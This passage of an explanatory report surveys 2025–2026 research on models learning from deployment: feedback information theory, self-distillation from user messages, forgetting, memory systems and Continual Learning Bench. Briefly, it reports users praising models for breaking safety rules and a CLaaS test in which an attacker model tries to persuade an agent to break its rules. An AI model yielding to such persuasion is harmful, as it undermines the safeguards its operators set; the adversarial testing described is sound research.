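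A product can save far more space by keeping written notes, and notes may be all a model needs to remember a client's preferences. Patel thinks notes are much worse for skills, and compares them to teaching the saxophone by having each beginner try it once and leave notes for the next. Context also can't combine the lessons of millions of users, because no context could hold them all. Training the model's weights can combine them, but it takes a lot of feedback.

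### How much an approval click can teach

Information theory measures how much a piece of feedback could teach a model. The less likely an event was, the more information it carries: an event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. Suppose a user approves of 95 per cent of a model's answers. An approval then carries only 0.07 bits, because it was nearly certain, and a disapproval carries 4.3 bits. The average is

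0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.3 ≈ 0.29 bits per click.

About three quarters of that comes from the rare disapprovals.

Ord estimates that a model gains up to about 3 bits from each token of text for most of pretraining. A text of 1,000 tokens could therefore provide 3,000 bits, roughly ten thousand times as much as one click on an answer of the same length. The gap widens as tasks get longer, because an agent that writes a million tokens before anyone approves or rejects the result still gets only 0.29 bits.

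*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* shows the effect in a small experiment where a model had to memorise a random number between 1 and N. In theory, a model that is given the answer can learn it from one example, while a model that is told only whether each guess is right needs a number of guesses proportional to N. Results from 60 training runs matched this prediction.

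Reinforcement learning works very well, although this reasoning implies that it should hardly work. Beren Millidge, in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), notes that it can produce large gains in as few as ten training steps. He argues that this is possible because most of the information in text is irrelevant to the task. When a model is trained to predict every word of a solution, most of what it learns is phrasing, whereas a reward depends only on whether the solution worked. As evidence, he says that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts provides far more bits than rewarding it for them, but gives worse results.

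Millidge still accepts that reinforcement learning provides too few bits to teach a model English, though he thinks it can adjust a capable model slightly in exactly the right direction. The same limit applies to live use. Clicks could teach Composer to make shorter edits more often, since it can already write them, but they couldn't teach it how a company's software fits together.

Besides clicking, users explain what was wrong, and tools return error messages. Sutton told Patel that agents should learn from everything they observe and that reward is a small, though crucial, part of it. One way to use this material is self-distillation, in which a developer trains the model to make the same predictions without the record of a session as it makes with the record. The model gets feedback on every token, and nobody has to score the result. But self-distillation can teach the model only what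 it worked out from the session.

### Learning from one user or from millions

Developers combine feedback from many users because of this shortage of information. By the usual statistical standards, a developer needs about 6,700 ratings of each version of a model to have a good chance of detecting a rise in approval from 95 to 96 per cent. One user rating 50 answers every working day would take more than a year to provide all these ratings. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Behdin and colleagues. If every request brought a rating, it would collect enough in about three seconds.

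Collecting feedback quickly matters because it loses value as the model changes. Reinforcement learning for language models works best with on-policy data, meaning attempts by the same version that is being trained. Millidge describes this kind of training as extremely sensitive to even slightly outdated attempts. The developer of a popular product can collect a large batch before the model's weights change, but one person's feedback would mostly concern versions that the developer had already replaced. Pooling many people's feedback also makes financial sense because, as Lambert points out, developers benefit from economies of scale when they serve a few models to many people.

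Pooling feedback works well for preferences that users share. If half of all programmers want detailed comments in their code and half want none, their ratings cancel out unless the model can distinguish the two groups. Patel observes that online learning has so far trained models on the same objective for everyone.

This is a serious problem for the big world argument. Sutton's best examples are the habits of particular clients and colleagues, which pooled ratings are worst at teaching. Pooled ratings are best at teaching models to do common tasks well, but those tasks are also the easiest for developers to simulate or to pay experts to demonstrate. With current algorithms, then, learning from live use is most practical for the tasks that developers least need it for. Its clearest advantage is in showing what large numbers of users want, which simulated tasks can easily misrepresent.

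A more sample-efficient algorithm would change this. If a model could learn from a week of one person's work, as people do, separate weights for each customer would make sense, and the model could learn even from a single failed product launch. Patel sees little sign of such an algorithm. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), he attributes most recent progress to more and better data, and doubts that models have become much better at learning from each training example.

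The same algorithm would make curated data more useful too. If a model needed only ten demonstrations to learn a job, a developer could hire an expert for a week to provide them instead of waiting for users. Better sample efficiency would therefore favour live use mainly where no demonstration is for sale or where the work keeps changing. The developer might then want to combine what separate copies of the model had learned. Sutton hopes that digital minds will share knowledge this way, but he warned Patel that what one copy brings back might corrupt the system that absorbs it.

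## Experiments that train models on their users' interactions

Users' written complaints and corrections contain far more information than their clicks, and a model that reads them can often identify what was wrong with its reply. In 2026, several research groups tried to use these messages and other records of models at work to make lasting changes to a model's weights. The models were small (1.7 to 14 billion weights), and in many of the experiments another model simulated the user.

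### Learning from the next message

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses self-distillation, with the user's next message as the extra information. The model rates each token of its reply twice, once without that message and once with it in the prompt, and training moves the ratings made without the message towards those made with it.

Each training example has three parts: x is the conversation up to and including the user's request, y is the model's reply, and o is the user's next message. The model, written π, gives the i-th token of the reply a probability π(yᵢ | x, y<ᵢ), where y<ᵢ means the tokens before it. Adding o to the prompt changes that probability, and the change gives the token a score:

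Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y<ᵢ) / π(yᵢ | x, y<ᵢ) ]

The score is positive if the user's message makes the token look like a better choice and negative if it makes it look worse. Training minimises

L = Σᵢ KL( π(· | x, y<ᵢ) ‖ π̄(· | x, o, y<ᵢ) )

The dot stands for every possible next token, and the bar means each update treats the hindsight version as a fixed target. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they match. Here it equals the average of −A over the tokens the model might write, so reducing it makes tokens with negative scores less likely.

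In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants the answer YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for YES or NO only. Suppose, to put illustrative numbers on it, that after writing YES the model had given a 60 per cent probability to a comma and 40 per cent to ending the reply. With the complaint in its prompt, it gives 5 per cent to the comma and 95 per cent to ending. The comma scores log(0.05/0.60) = −2.48 and ending scores log(0.95/0.40) = 0.87, so the divergence at this point in the reply is

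0.60 × 2.48 − 0.40 × 0.87 ≈ 1.1

The user didn't object to YES, so its divergence is close to zero and its probability hardly changes. The update therefore teaches the model to stop after YES but barely changes its answer about water. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole reply, including the correct part.

Some follow-up messages have nothing to do with the reply, as when a user receives a draft email and then asks what 27 × 4 is. Such a message barely changes the probabilities, so the scores are close to zero and the model learns almost nothing from it. The developer therefore doesn't need a separate program to decide which messages contain feedback.

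### Results from old conversations and simulated users

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. They drew about 50,000 training examples from 14,000 conversations. These came from a subset that contains about 3 per cent of WildChat and favours conversations in which users express dissatisfaction or ask for revisions. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the replies, so the four models were learning off-policy, from complaints about other models' replies.

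They also trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on 14,000 conversations chosen at random. The table gives its benchmark scores.

| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
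| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are real but small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so an improvement of 1.1 points means about six more correct answers. Training on randomly chosen conversations produced roughly half the gain on the first two benchmarks and slightly worse results in maths and coding, so careful selection still matters when the data comes from users. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved most on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 in maths and coding. Two versions of a third model, Olmo3-7B, gained less than 2 points on every benchmark.

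Copying GPT-4 is an unlikely explanation for the models' results, because when Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the replies in the logs, its AlpacaEval score halved to 18.9. But they didn't train a model on a similar amount of feedback from paid raters, so the experiment doesn't show whether users' messages are better than feedback a developer could buy.

The same method adapted much faster to individual users, although these users were simulated. Qwen3-8B played a user who preferred short, casual answers and commented on each reply from Qwen3-4B. After 50 interactions, or about three weight updates, the trained Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85 per cent of comparisons, and after 200 interactions in over 95 per cent. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference, the model soon adapted.

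This is far fewer interactions than button clicks alone would require, because every comment here stated what was wrong. Real people give less helpful feedback than the simulated user, which was told to comment only on its listed preferences. The same model, with the same list, then judged the results. The task was also easy, since any language model already knows how to write a short answer. In most cases, putting the preferences in the prompt worked about as well.

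### Learning from a record of attempts

A follow-up message concerns one reply, but an agent also gathers experience that could help with many later tasks. The developer may have no reward signal and no access to the environment where the agent works, such as a customer's computer system. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage method, developed at Microsoft, that needs only text records of the agent's interactions.

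In the first stage, the model reads the records one at a time and writes down general lessons. If τᵢ is the i-th record and eᵢ₋₁ is the list of lessons so far, the model writes new lessons e′ᵢ and adds them to the list:

e′ᵢ ~ π(· | τᵢ, eᵢ₋₁),  eᵢ = [eᵢ₋₁ ; e′ᵢ]

It does this for 15 to 50 records, and repeats the whole process ten times to produce ten different lists.

The second stage transfers the lessons into the weights. The developer takes another set of records and cuts each one off just before a move by the model. A student copy of the model then writes its own next move without seeing the lessons. A teacher copy, with frozen weights and one of the lists in its prompt, gives its own probabilities at each token the student writes. Training minimises the average difference:

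L = (1/|y|) Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y<ₜ) ‖ π_teacher(· | e, x, y<ₜ) )

Here x is the shortened record, e is the list of lessons, y is the student's response and |y| is its length in tokens. This objective is nearly the same as the previous one, with the lessons in place of the user's message. The teacher rates the tokens rather than the outcome, so nobody has to carry out the student's move, and the developer can train the model without access to the customer's system. The updated model then returns to deployment and produces new records for the next round.

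Dong and colleagues tested this on two text games with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a 3 × 3 grid while avoiding two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target in a 6 × 6 grid. The researchers removed the rules from the prompt, so the models had to work them out.

A model with 4 billion weights solved 7.5 per cent of Sokoban puzzles without any experience. Adding raw records of earlier games to its prompt raised this to 10.9 per cent, and adding the lessons raised it to 18.2 per cent. Training on the lessons raised it to 21.4 per cent, but training on the raw records raised it only to 7.8 per cent. In Frozen Lake, the smallest model improved from 7.3 to 31.1 per cent with its own lessons but only to 22.7 per cent with lessons from a larger model, perhaps because the larger model's strategies were too hard for it to use. Pass rates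 rose again in later rounds, and the smallest model's IFEval score stayed close to where it started. That score fell when the researchers trained the student on off-policy responses written by the teacher.

Some of the lessons were wrong. The sample list that Dong and colleagues print for Sokoban describes the box as an obstacle and includes an instruction to walk to the target, although the aim is to push the box there. The pass rate may have improved anyway because the list also contains sound advice about avoiding illegal moves. A method without a reward cannot detect false lessons, so the second stage trains them into the model.

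Both games end in a clear win or loss, so the researchers could have compared their method with ordinary RL, but they did not. The games are also simulated, with no real users. The experiment is best understood as a test of whether a model can learn from records alone, and it shows that small models can, at least in simple games.

### How noisy users' feedback is

People respond less consistently than a game does. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, and most of it was negative. A developer could learn a lot from this feedback about where its product disappoints people.

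Training on this feedback was harder. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find it, the model found only 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained none. Praise was a poor guide to quality. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the model for breaking its safety rules.

Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite replies that users had complained about, addressing each complaint, and then trained a model on the rewritten replies. The trained model did better on MTBench, a set of short questions, but not on WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones. They also compared the rewritten replies with fresh answers that the stronger model wrote without seeing the old reply or the complaint. On one of their two datasets, an automatic scorer preferred the rewritten reply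 in only 48 per cent of cases when it could see the complaint, and in 19 per cent when it could not. This suggests that for many of these requests, the stronger model did as well without the user's feedback.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the automatic scorers are at fault. They asked models to revise 1,000 replies from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 70 per cent of cases without feedback and 89 per cent with it. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 26 and 53 per cent. They then showed a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both revisions from each case where only the one made with feedback had fixed the problem. It chose the correct revision in 34 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54 per cent of Qwen3-8B's.

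Researchers have suggested that a model that can't find a mistake also can't recognise the correction, so it prefers whichever version reads better. If they are right, a developer that uses a model to filter its users' feedback will tend to discard the corrections the model most needs.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence from real conversations is weak. It relies on another model to judge whether each revision fixed the problem, and human checkers agreed with those judgments only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much higher, at 0.81, in a separate test that used errors the researchers had inserted. In that test, feedback raised Gemini's success rate from 86 to 96 per cent and Qwen's from 43 to 78 per cent.

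Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't change any weights. A complaint can help a model fix one reply without applying to other users. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, which doesn't mean every pasta recipe should be vegan. By their count, only 47.9 per cent of the real feedback applied to all users who might ask the same question.

The stronger model also gained less from feedback in both tests, because it could already fix more of the mistakes alone. Frontier models are even stronger, so they may learn less from an ordinary user's complaint. Feedback should still be valuable for mistakes that a model can't find by itself, if the developer can identify them.

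### Separating lessons from noise

Two groups have built systems that sort user feedback before training on it. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a "signal-or-noise dilemma". When feedback conflicts with a model's predictions, the user may have information the model lacks or may be wrong, and the model can't distinguish the two cases.

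Their system turns each complaint into a short list of rules for a good answer and groups similar requests together. It then has the model predict the rules without seeing the complaint. If the predictions are close, the system trains a small set of additional weights to answer such requests directly. If they are far off, it trains a separate critic that suggests changes to the model's draft, so that doubtful feedback doesn't alter how the model writes its first answer. This precaution is sensible, but it means that the model's first answers change only in response to feedback it could nearly have predicted, from which it has the least to learn.

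The group tested Qwen3-8B and the 14-billion-weight phi-4 on MemoryBench, a benchmark where a model simulates the user. Standard training on the same data, tested with two methods, two models and four types of task, left the model worse than before in 10 of 16 cases. The worst case was phi-4 on tasks with long inputs and short outputs, where one method cut the score from 46.5 to 32.6. The new system raised it from 46.5 to 52.6 and improved on the untrained model in every category, though often by only a point or two.

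Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, divide each user message into separate points and sort them into three types. A "Fix" is something every good answer needed, such as a factual correction. A "Spec" is an optional preference, such as an analogy from cooking. A "Null" teaches nothing about the original task, such as a request for an unrelated poem. They train one set of added weights on the Fixes by self-distillation, and another to learn when to suggest a preference. When Qwen3-8B sorted the points in 15,000 real examples from WildChat, it classed 19 per cent as Fixes, 43 per cent as Specs and 38 per cent as Nulls.

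On MemoryBench, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9. Li and colleagues also ran Kleine Buening's method, which reached only 49.6 and slightly lowered the score of Ministral 3, a 14-billion-weight model. The comparison may be unfair to the older method, because they trained only a small set of added weights but kept that method's original learning rate, a tenth of the rate they used for their own.

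They also compared feedback from simulated and real users. Another model checked whether each piece was relevant, specific, and clear enough to diagnose the problem and act on it. Feedback from simulated users passed on 97.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 50.4 per cent for real users, and matching the types of task hardly narrowed the gap. Results that depend on simulated users, including the fast personalisation above, are therefore likely to look better than they would in a real product.

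### One attempt at each task

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can learn when it gets only one attempt at each task, as most deployed agents do. The system (short for "continual learning as a service") stores each attempt and its reward and reuses them in many later updates. One graphics processor serves the model while another trains it, and the new weights go into use without a pause.

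In each of 100 scenarios, the agent had to keep following a set of rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them, changing tactics as the agent improved. Qwen3-8B followed the rules 27.2 per cent of the time without training and 24.1 per cent with earlier examples in its prompt. Two standard RL methods raised the rate to 43.9 and 49.0 per cent, and self-distillation raised it to 75.2 per cent.

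That last figure includes scenarios the model had already trained on. On new scenarios, self-distillation averaged 61.2 per cent and examples in the prompt averaged 28.3 per cent, so the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training data. This suggests that lack of repetition is a smaller obstacle than it seemed, provided that many tasks use the same skill. All 100 scenarios used the same skill, and a program scored each one. A model that gets one chance to launch a product, and waits a year for the result, has neither a set of similar tasks to learn from nor a program to score its work.

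Reusing old attempts also has a limit. When Fallah and colleagues used one of the standard methods, keeping each attempt for longer improved performance up to 25 updates, but performance collapsed at 50. By then the stored attempts were too different from what the current model would produce. Self-distillation still worked when attempts were kept for 50 updates.

### Echo's test on working programmers

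Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, trained a model on code written by users of a live product. Over 10,000 programmers at Tencent Cloud use its coding assistant, CodeBuddy, every day, and each sends it an average of 273 code-completion requests. The system records the code before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer has finished editing there, and treats the resulting code as the correct completion. A language model trims it to the length of a useful suggestion, and filters remove errors, passwords and unusual edits. The team then used 50,000 examples to train a model with about 7 billion weights to produce that code directly.

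Programmers at Tencent had accepted 25.7 per cent of the suggestions from a version trained on conventional data. Five months later they accepted 35.7 per cent. Among users outside the company, acceptance rose from 25.0 to 37.6 per cent. The share of all code inside Tencent that came from the model also rose, from 35.2 to 38.3 per cent, so acceptance did not rise only because the model made fewer suggestions. The training data did include examples where the model should make none.

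The cause of the improvement is less clear. The team kept changing its filters and mix of examples over the five months, and it doesn't report results for a model trained on ordinary code that was prepared as carefully. The training objective also ignores the model's own suggestion and uses only the surrounding code and the programmer's final code, which an editor without AI could have recorded. Echo is therefore good evidence that recordings of everyday work make useful training data, but much weaker evidence that a model benefits from having its own mistakes corrected.

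### Users, model sizes and rounds

Only Echo measured its results with people using a live product. The other experiments relied on old logs, games or simulated users, and few ran for long.

| Experiment | Source of feedback | Largest model (weights) | Repeated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Old logs; simulated users | 8 billion | 1,500 simulated interactions |
| Dong and colleagues, Microsoft | Text games | 8 billion | Two or three rounds |
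| Wang and colleagues | Old logs; simulated users | 14 billion | Two simulated rounds |
| Li and colleagues | Old logs; simulated users | 14 billion | Two simulated rounds |
| Fallah and colleagues | Simulated attackers and a scoring program | 8 billion | 100 scenarios, with updates throughout |
| Dong and colleagues, Tencent | Live programmers | 7 billion | Five months of revised versions |

Researchers can use old logs to test whether users' words contain something a model can learn, but not how users would react to the changed model, because the conversations are already over. Simulated users do react, but Kleine Buening's 1,500 interactions amount to about 47 weight updates. A product that updated its model every five hours would pass that number in ten days. Errors that build up slowly, such as when the model learns something false that affects the next round of records, might not appear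 in such short experiments.

The results could be stronger or weaker with larger models. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that their method worked best with models that understood the follow-up messages well, which favours frontier models. But frontier models also make fewer of the mistakes that ordinary users notice. The experiments don't show how much users' feedback would add to a model already trained on the best curated data available, and only a developer with both that data and the feedback could run the comparison.

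## Experiments on forgetting and on memory as a substitute for weight updates

Training a model on its users' feedback can damage unrelated abilities. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, is one of the main technical reasons not to update a released model's weights. Keeping information in notes or long contexts seems to avoid it because the weights stay fixed. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured how well each approach learns and how much it forgets, but few compared the two directly.

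### How new training overwrites old abilities

A network's abilities share the same weights, so a change that helps with one task can hurt another. For example, a model with only two weights might multiply each of its two inputs by a weight and add the results. Its old task is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, which it does with weights of 1 and 1. Its new task is to answer 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training on the new task raises the first weight to 3 but doesn't change the second, because that weight is multiplied by 0. The model now gets the new task right but answers 4 on the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but training on the new task alone won't reach them.

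Training does find 3 and −1 if the developer mixes in examples of the old task. Developers often do this, as Transformer explains. But it makes each update more expensive, and the developer has to know which abilities to protect, including those from safety training.

Researchers described catastrophic forgetting in small networks as early as 1989 and still disagree about whether larger networks forget less. Fallah and colleagues write that forgetting gets worse as language models grow. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal write that larger models are more robust to forgetting. Both cite the same study by Luo and colleagues as evidence.

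A network can also become worse at learning new tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, 2023) demonstrated this on sequences of tasks made from two standard image collections, MNIST and ImageNet. Plasticity declined across a wide range of network designs and training algorithms. Penalising large weights helped substantially, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2024.

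The group also proposed a fix called continual backpropagation. After each example, the algorithm gives new random weights to a small fraction of the network's least-used units. Ordinary training sets random weights only once, at the start, whereas this method keeps supplying fresh units that can learn something new. In the experiments, it appeared to preserve plasticity indefinitely.

Loss of plasticity matters most for a developer who repeatedly updates the same weights. Cursor has sometimes released a new Composer checkpoint every five hours. At that rate, the same weights would go through about 1,750 updates in a year if each update started from the previous checkpoint. A developer can avoid the problem by occasionally starting again from a newly pretrained model. The image experiments don't show how many updates a large language model could take before it needed to be replaced in this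 way.

### Why RL tends to forget less

How much a model forgets also depends on how the developer trains it. Shenfeld and colleagues compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate answers from another source. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B, a model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested each copy on six unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a 7-billion-weight robot model to pick up a can in a simulator and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

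Settings such as the learning rate affect both learning and forgetting, so the researchers trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs each achieved. The RL models improved at the new tasks while their scores on the old benchmarks barely changed. The models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but consistently lost old abilities. In mathematics, even a small improvement for these models came with a sharp drop in other abilities.

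Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best predictor was how far the model's answers *on the new task* had moved from the original model's answers:

D = E [ KL( π₀(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, and E is the average over prompts x from the new task. KL is the same divergence that self-distillation uses.

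They studied this relationship in a toy task where a small network has to tell even digits from odd ones. Any label of the right kind counts, so the network may correctly label a picture of a 4 as an 8. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the original network gives a picture of a 4 a 40 per cent probability of being a 4, 10 per cent of being an 8, and 50 per cent of being odd. RL rewards both even labels, so it can keep the network's preference for 4 and end at 78, 20 and 2 per cent. If the training labels always say 8, supervised fine-tuning might end at 1, 97 and 2 per cent. Both networks are right 98 per cent of the time, but they have moved by different amounts:

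RL: 0.40 log(0.40/0.78) + 0.10 log(0.10/0.20) + 0.50 log(0.50/0.02) ≈ 1.3

Supervised: 0.40 log(0.40/0.01) + 0.10 log(0.10/0.97) + 0.50 log(0.50/0.02) ≈ 2.9

In the toy task, a curve based on this divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about a separate image task, compared with at most 58 per cent for measures of how much the weights had changed. In the language-model experiments, the divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

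RL forgets less than supervised fine-tuning because it trains on-policy, on answers the model itself produced. When the researchers gave the toy network the correct labels that required the smallest shift, supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than RL. Learning from mistakes doesn't explain the difference between the two methods. A simplified form of RL that learns only from successful attempts forgot about as little as the full version, and a method that learned from other models' failures forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning.

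This favours some ways of using deployment data over others. Tencent trained its code-completion model to reproduce code that programmers had finished themselves, and that code could be very different from what the model would have written. Composer's RL uses the model's own attempts, which should cause less forgetting. A developer can also measure the divergence during training without testing every old ability.

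But RL forgets less partly because it mostly strengthens answers the model already gives some of the time. A model is very unlikely to guess how a particular company schedules its repairs, so learning this would probably require changing the model more. The low forgetting seen in mathematics may therefore not carry over to the local knowledge that live use is supposed to provide. Shenfeld and colleagues also caution that nobody knows whether their result holds at frontier scale. They did not test RL on attempts from a slightly older version of the model, which live systems often have to use.

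Later experiments partly support them. In Microsoft's text games, only off-policy training weakened a model's ability to follow instructions. Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop from a model's best score on earlier scenarios to its final score. One standard RL method lost 5.4 points and another lost 8.3, compared with 4.2 for self-distillation. The scenarios all test the same skill, so the drops are weak evidence about unrelated abilities, but they show that RL alone doesn't prevent forgetting. *CGL*, a study of agents that operate software through its graphical interface, describes forgetting and slow adaptation as the problems with existing training and tries to balance supervised fine-tuning and RL.

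### Methods designed for continual learning

Google's Nested Learning changes the network's design so that some layers update quickly in response to new information, while others change slowly to protect old knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard language models on several benchmarks, but the tests didn't examine whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was probably only making the model "forget a little bit less".

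*Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) presents a method that divides a model's learned memories among several expert modules. In the experiments, Qwen3-4B trained on mathematics, science and code one after another, in three different orders. The method had the highest final average in every order, which suggests that its advantage doesn't depend on the order.

These models are all small. HOPE has between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, Qwen3-4B has 4 billion, and the model in Fallah's experiment has 8 billion. Transformer gives an estimate of a trillion weights for Gemini 3 Pro. Learning three subjects in a row is also a much easier test than learning from the constant mixture of requests a general assistant receives.

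### Forgetting with fixed weights

Agents with fixed weights can improve by storing what they learn as text. *CLIN* (2023) describes an early example from the Allen Institute for AI, tested on simulated science tasks such as growing a plant. With repeated attempts at the same task, the agent beat Reflexion, an earlier system that also reflected on its mistakes, by 23 points. Its stored lessons also raised its first-attempt performance on new tasks by 13 points.

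An agent with a growing memory can still forget, because it can put only a few memories into its context at a time and may retrieve the wrong ones. *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) tested this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent practised 200 tasks of the form "put X in Y" and then 200 of the form "put a clean X in Y".

Without memory, the agent succeeded on 54 per cent of the cleaning tasks. Giving it full records of earlier cleaning tasks raised this to 80.5 per cent. Adding records of the simpler tasks lowered it to 71 per cent, because those records showed the agent how to move an object without washing it first. Success fell most, by 26 points, on the tasks that the agent couldn't do without memory.

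Hu and colleagues also tried storing short general lessons instead of full records. Adding lessons from the simpler tasks then raised success on the cleaning tasks from 65.5 to 72 per cent. They conclude that general lessons transfer better, but on the cleaning tasks the agent started much lower than it had with full records and ended at almost the same level. The evidence is stronger in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, where the agent reached 55 per cent with lessons from both kinds of task, 46 per cent with full records and 49 per cent without memory.

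To measure forgetting, the researchers reversed the task order and then returned to the harder tasks. When the agent stored full records, its success on those tasks fell by 5.5 points in ALFWorld and 4 in BabyAI. When it stored lessons, its success fell by 3.5 points in ALFWorld but rose by 3.5 in BabyAI. Storing each lesson separately in BabyAI helped in one task order but removed the benefit in the other, because many lessons were nearly identical and the agent couldn't usefully choose among them.

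Keeping separate memories for different kinds of task can help. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) reports that this raised average performance on repeated rounds of code repair from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger set of trials, separate memories beat one shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so the shared memory did slightly worse than no new learning at all. The system also tested each proposed lesson before storing it, which is possible for code but much harder for advice about a client.

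### Continual Learning Bench

A benchmark for learning needs tasks where earlier experience helps with later ones. A series of unrelated mathematics problems wouldn't work, because solving one doesn't help with the next. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains 301 problems in six sequences with hidden patterns to discover, such as the habits of a poker opponent or the layout of a codebase.

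In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing names and inconsistent price formats. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so it helps to remember what a column means instead of looking it up again. Halfway through, the database changes and some tables get new names, so the agent also has to notice when its knowledge is out of date.

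Each system attempts the problems twice, once keeping its experience and once starting afresh every time. The difference between the two scores is its gain. To compare different tasks, the researchers divide this by the most the system could have gained:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it has a normalised gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25 per cent. Because the gain leaves out what a system could already do, a weak model that learns a lot can have a higher gain than a strong model that learns little.

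The benchmark also splits the gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first problem after the environment changes, before the agent has any feedback on the new conditions. Plasticity is the gain on later problems, as the agent adapts.

The simplest system keeps the whole history in the model's context. Another has the model write its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, and ACE maintains a playbook that it revises after each problem. The coding products Claude Code and Codex compress their history when it gets too long. The table shows each system's normalised gain in per cent, with 95 per cent margins where the researchers calculated them.

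| Model | Full history | Own notes | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | Claude Code 23.9 ± 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | Mem0 20.2 ± 5.9; Codex 14.6; ACE 8.6 ± 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | – |

The results suggest that elaborate memory systems don't reliably beat keeping the full history over sequences of this length. Asawa and colleagues go further and conclude that the full history works better than dedicated memory systems, but that is too strong. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as the full history and cost the same, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with notes than with the full history. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, which had slightly different figures in late November 2026, put Mem0 ahead of the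 full history for GPT-5.4, at 22.4 against 18.9 per cent.

The best system, Sonnet with its full history, still achieved only a quarter of the possible gain, although results varied a lot between tasks. Claude Code achieved 65 per cent in sales forecasting and 44 per cent in the database task. Sonnet with its full history gained very little in the codebase task, the closest to how people use coding assistants. No system learned the hidden pattern in a series of medical studies, even though experts had judged it learnable.

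In the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026), the lead researcher gave examples of the model failing to properly use information that the system had stored. One agent decided its sales forecast was too high, lowered it, and then decided the new one was too low. It went back to the original forecast, although the two results together pointed to something in between. Another agent had relevant notes about a medical study but dismissed them as belonging to a different study.

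The newest model in these results dates from April 2026, and the leaderboard had no Claude Fable or GPT-6 model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 lists a long-context test but no continual-learning benchmark. When it released the model in June, however, Anthropic reported that letting Fable 5 keep notes in files while it played the card game Slay the Spire improved its performance three times as much as it did for Claude Opus 4.8. The ratio doesn't show how large either improvement was, but it suggests that newer models may be getting better at using notes.

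### AgentCL

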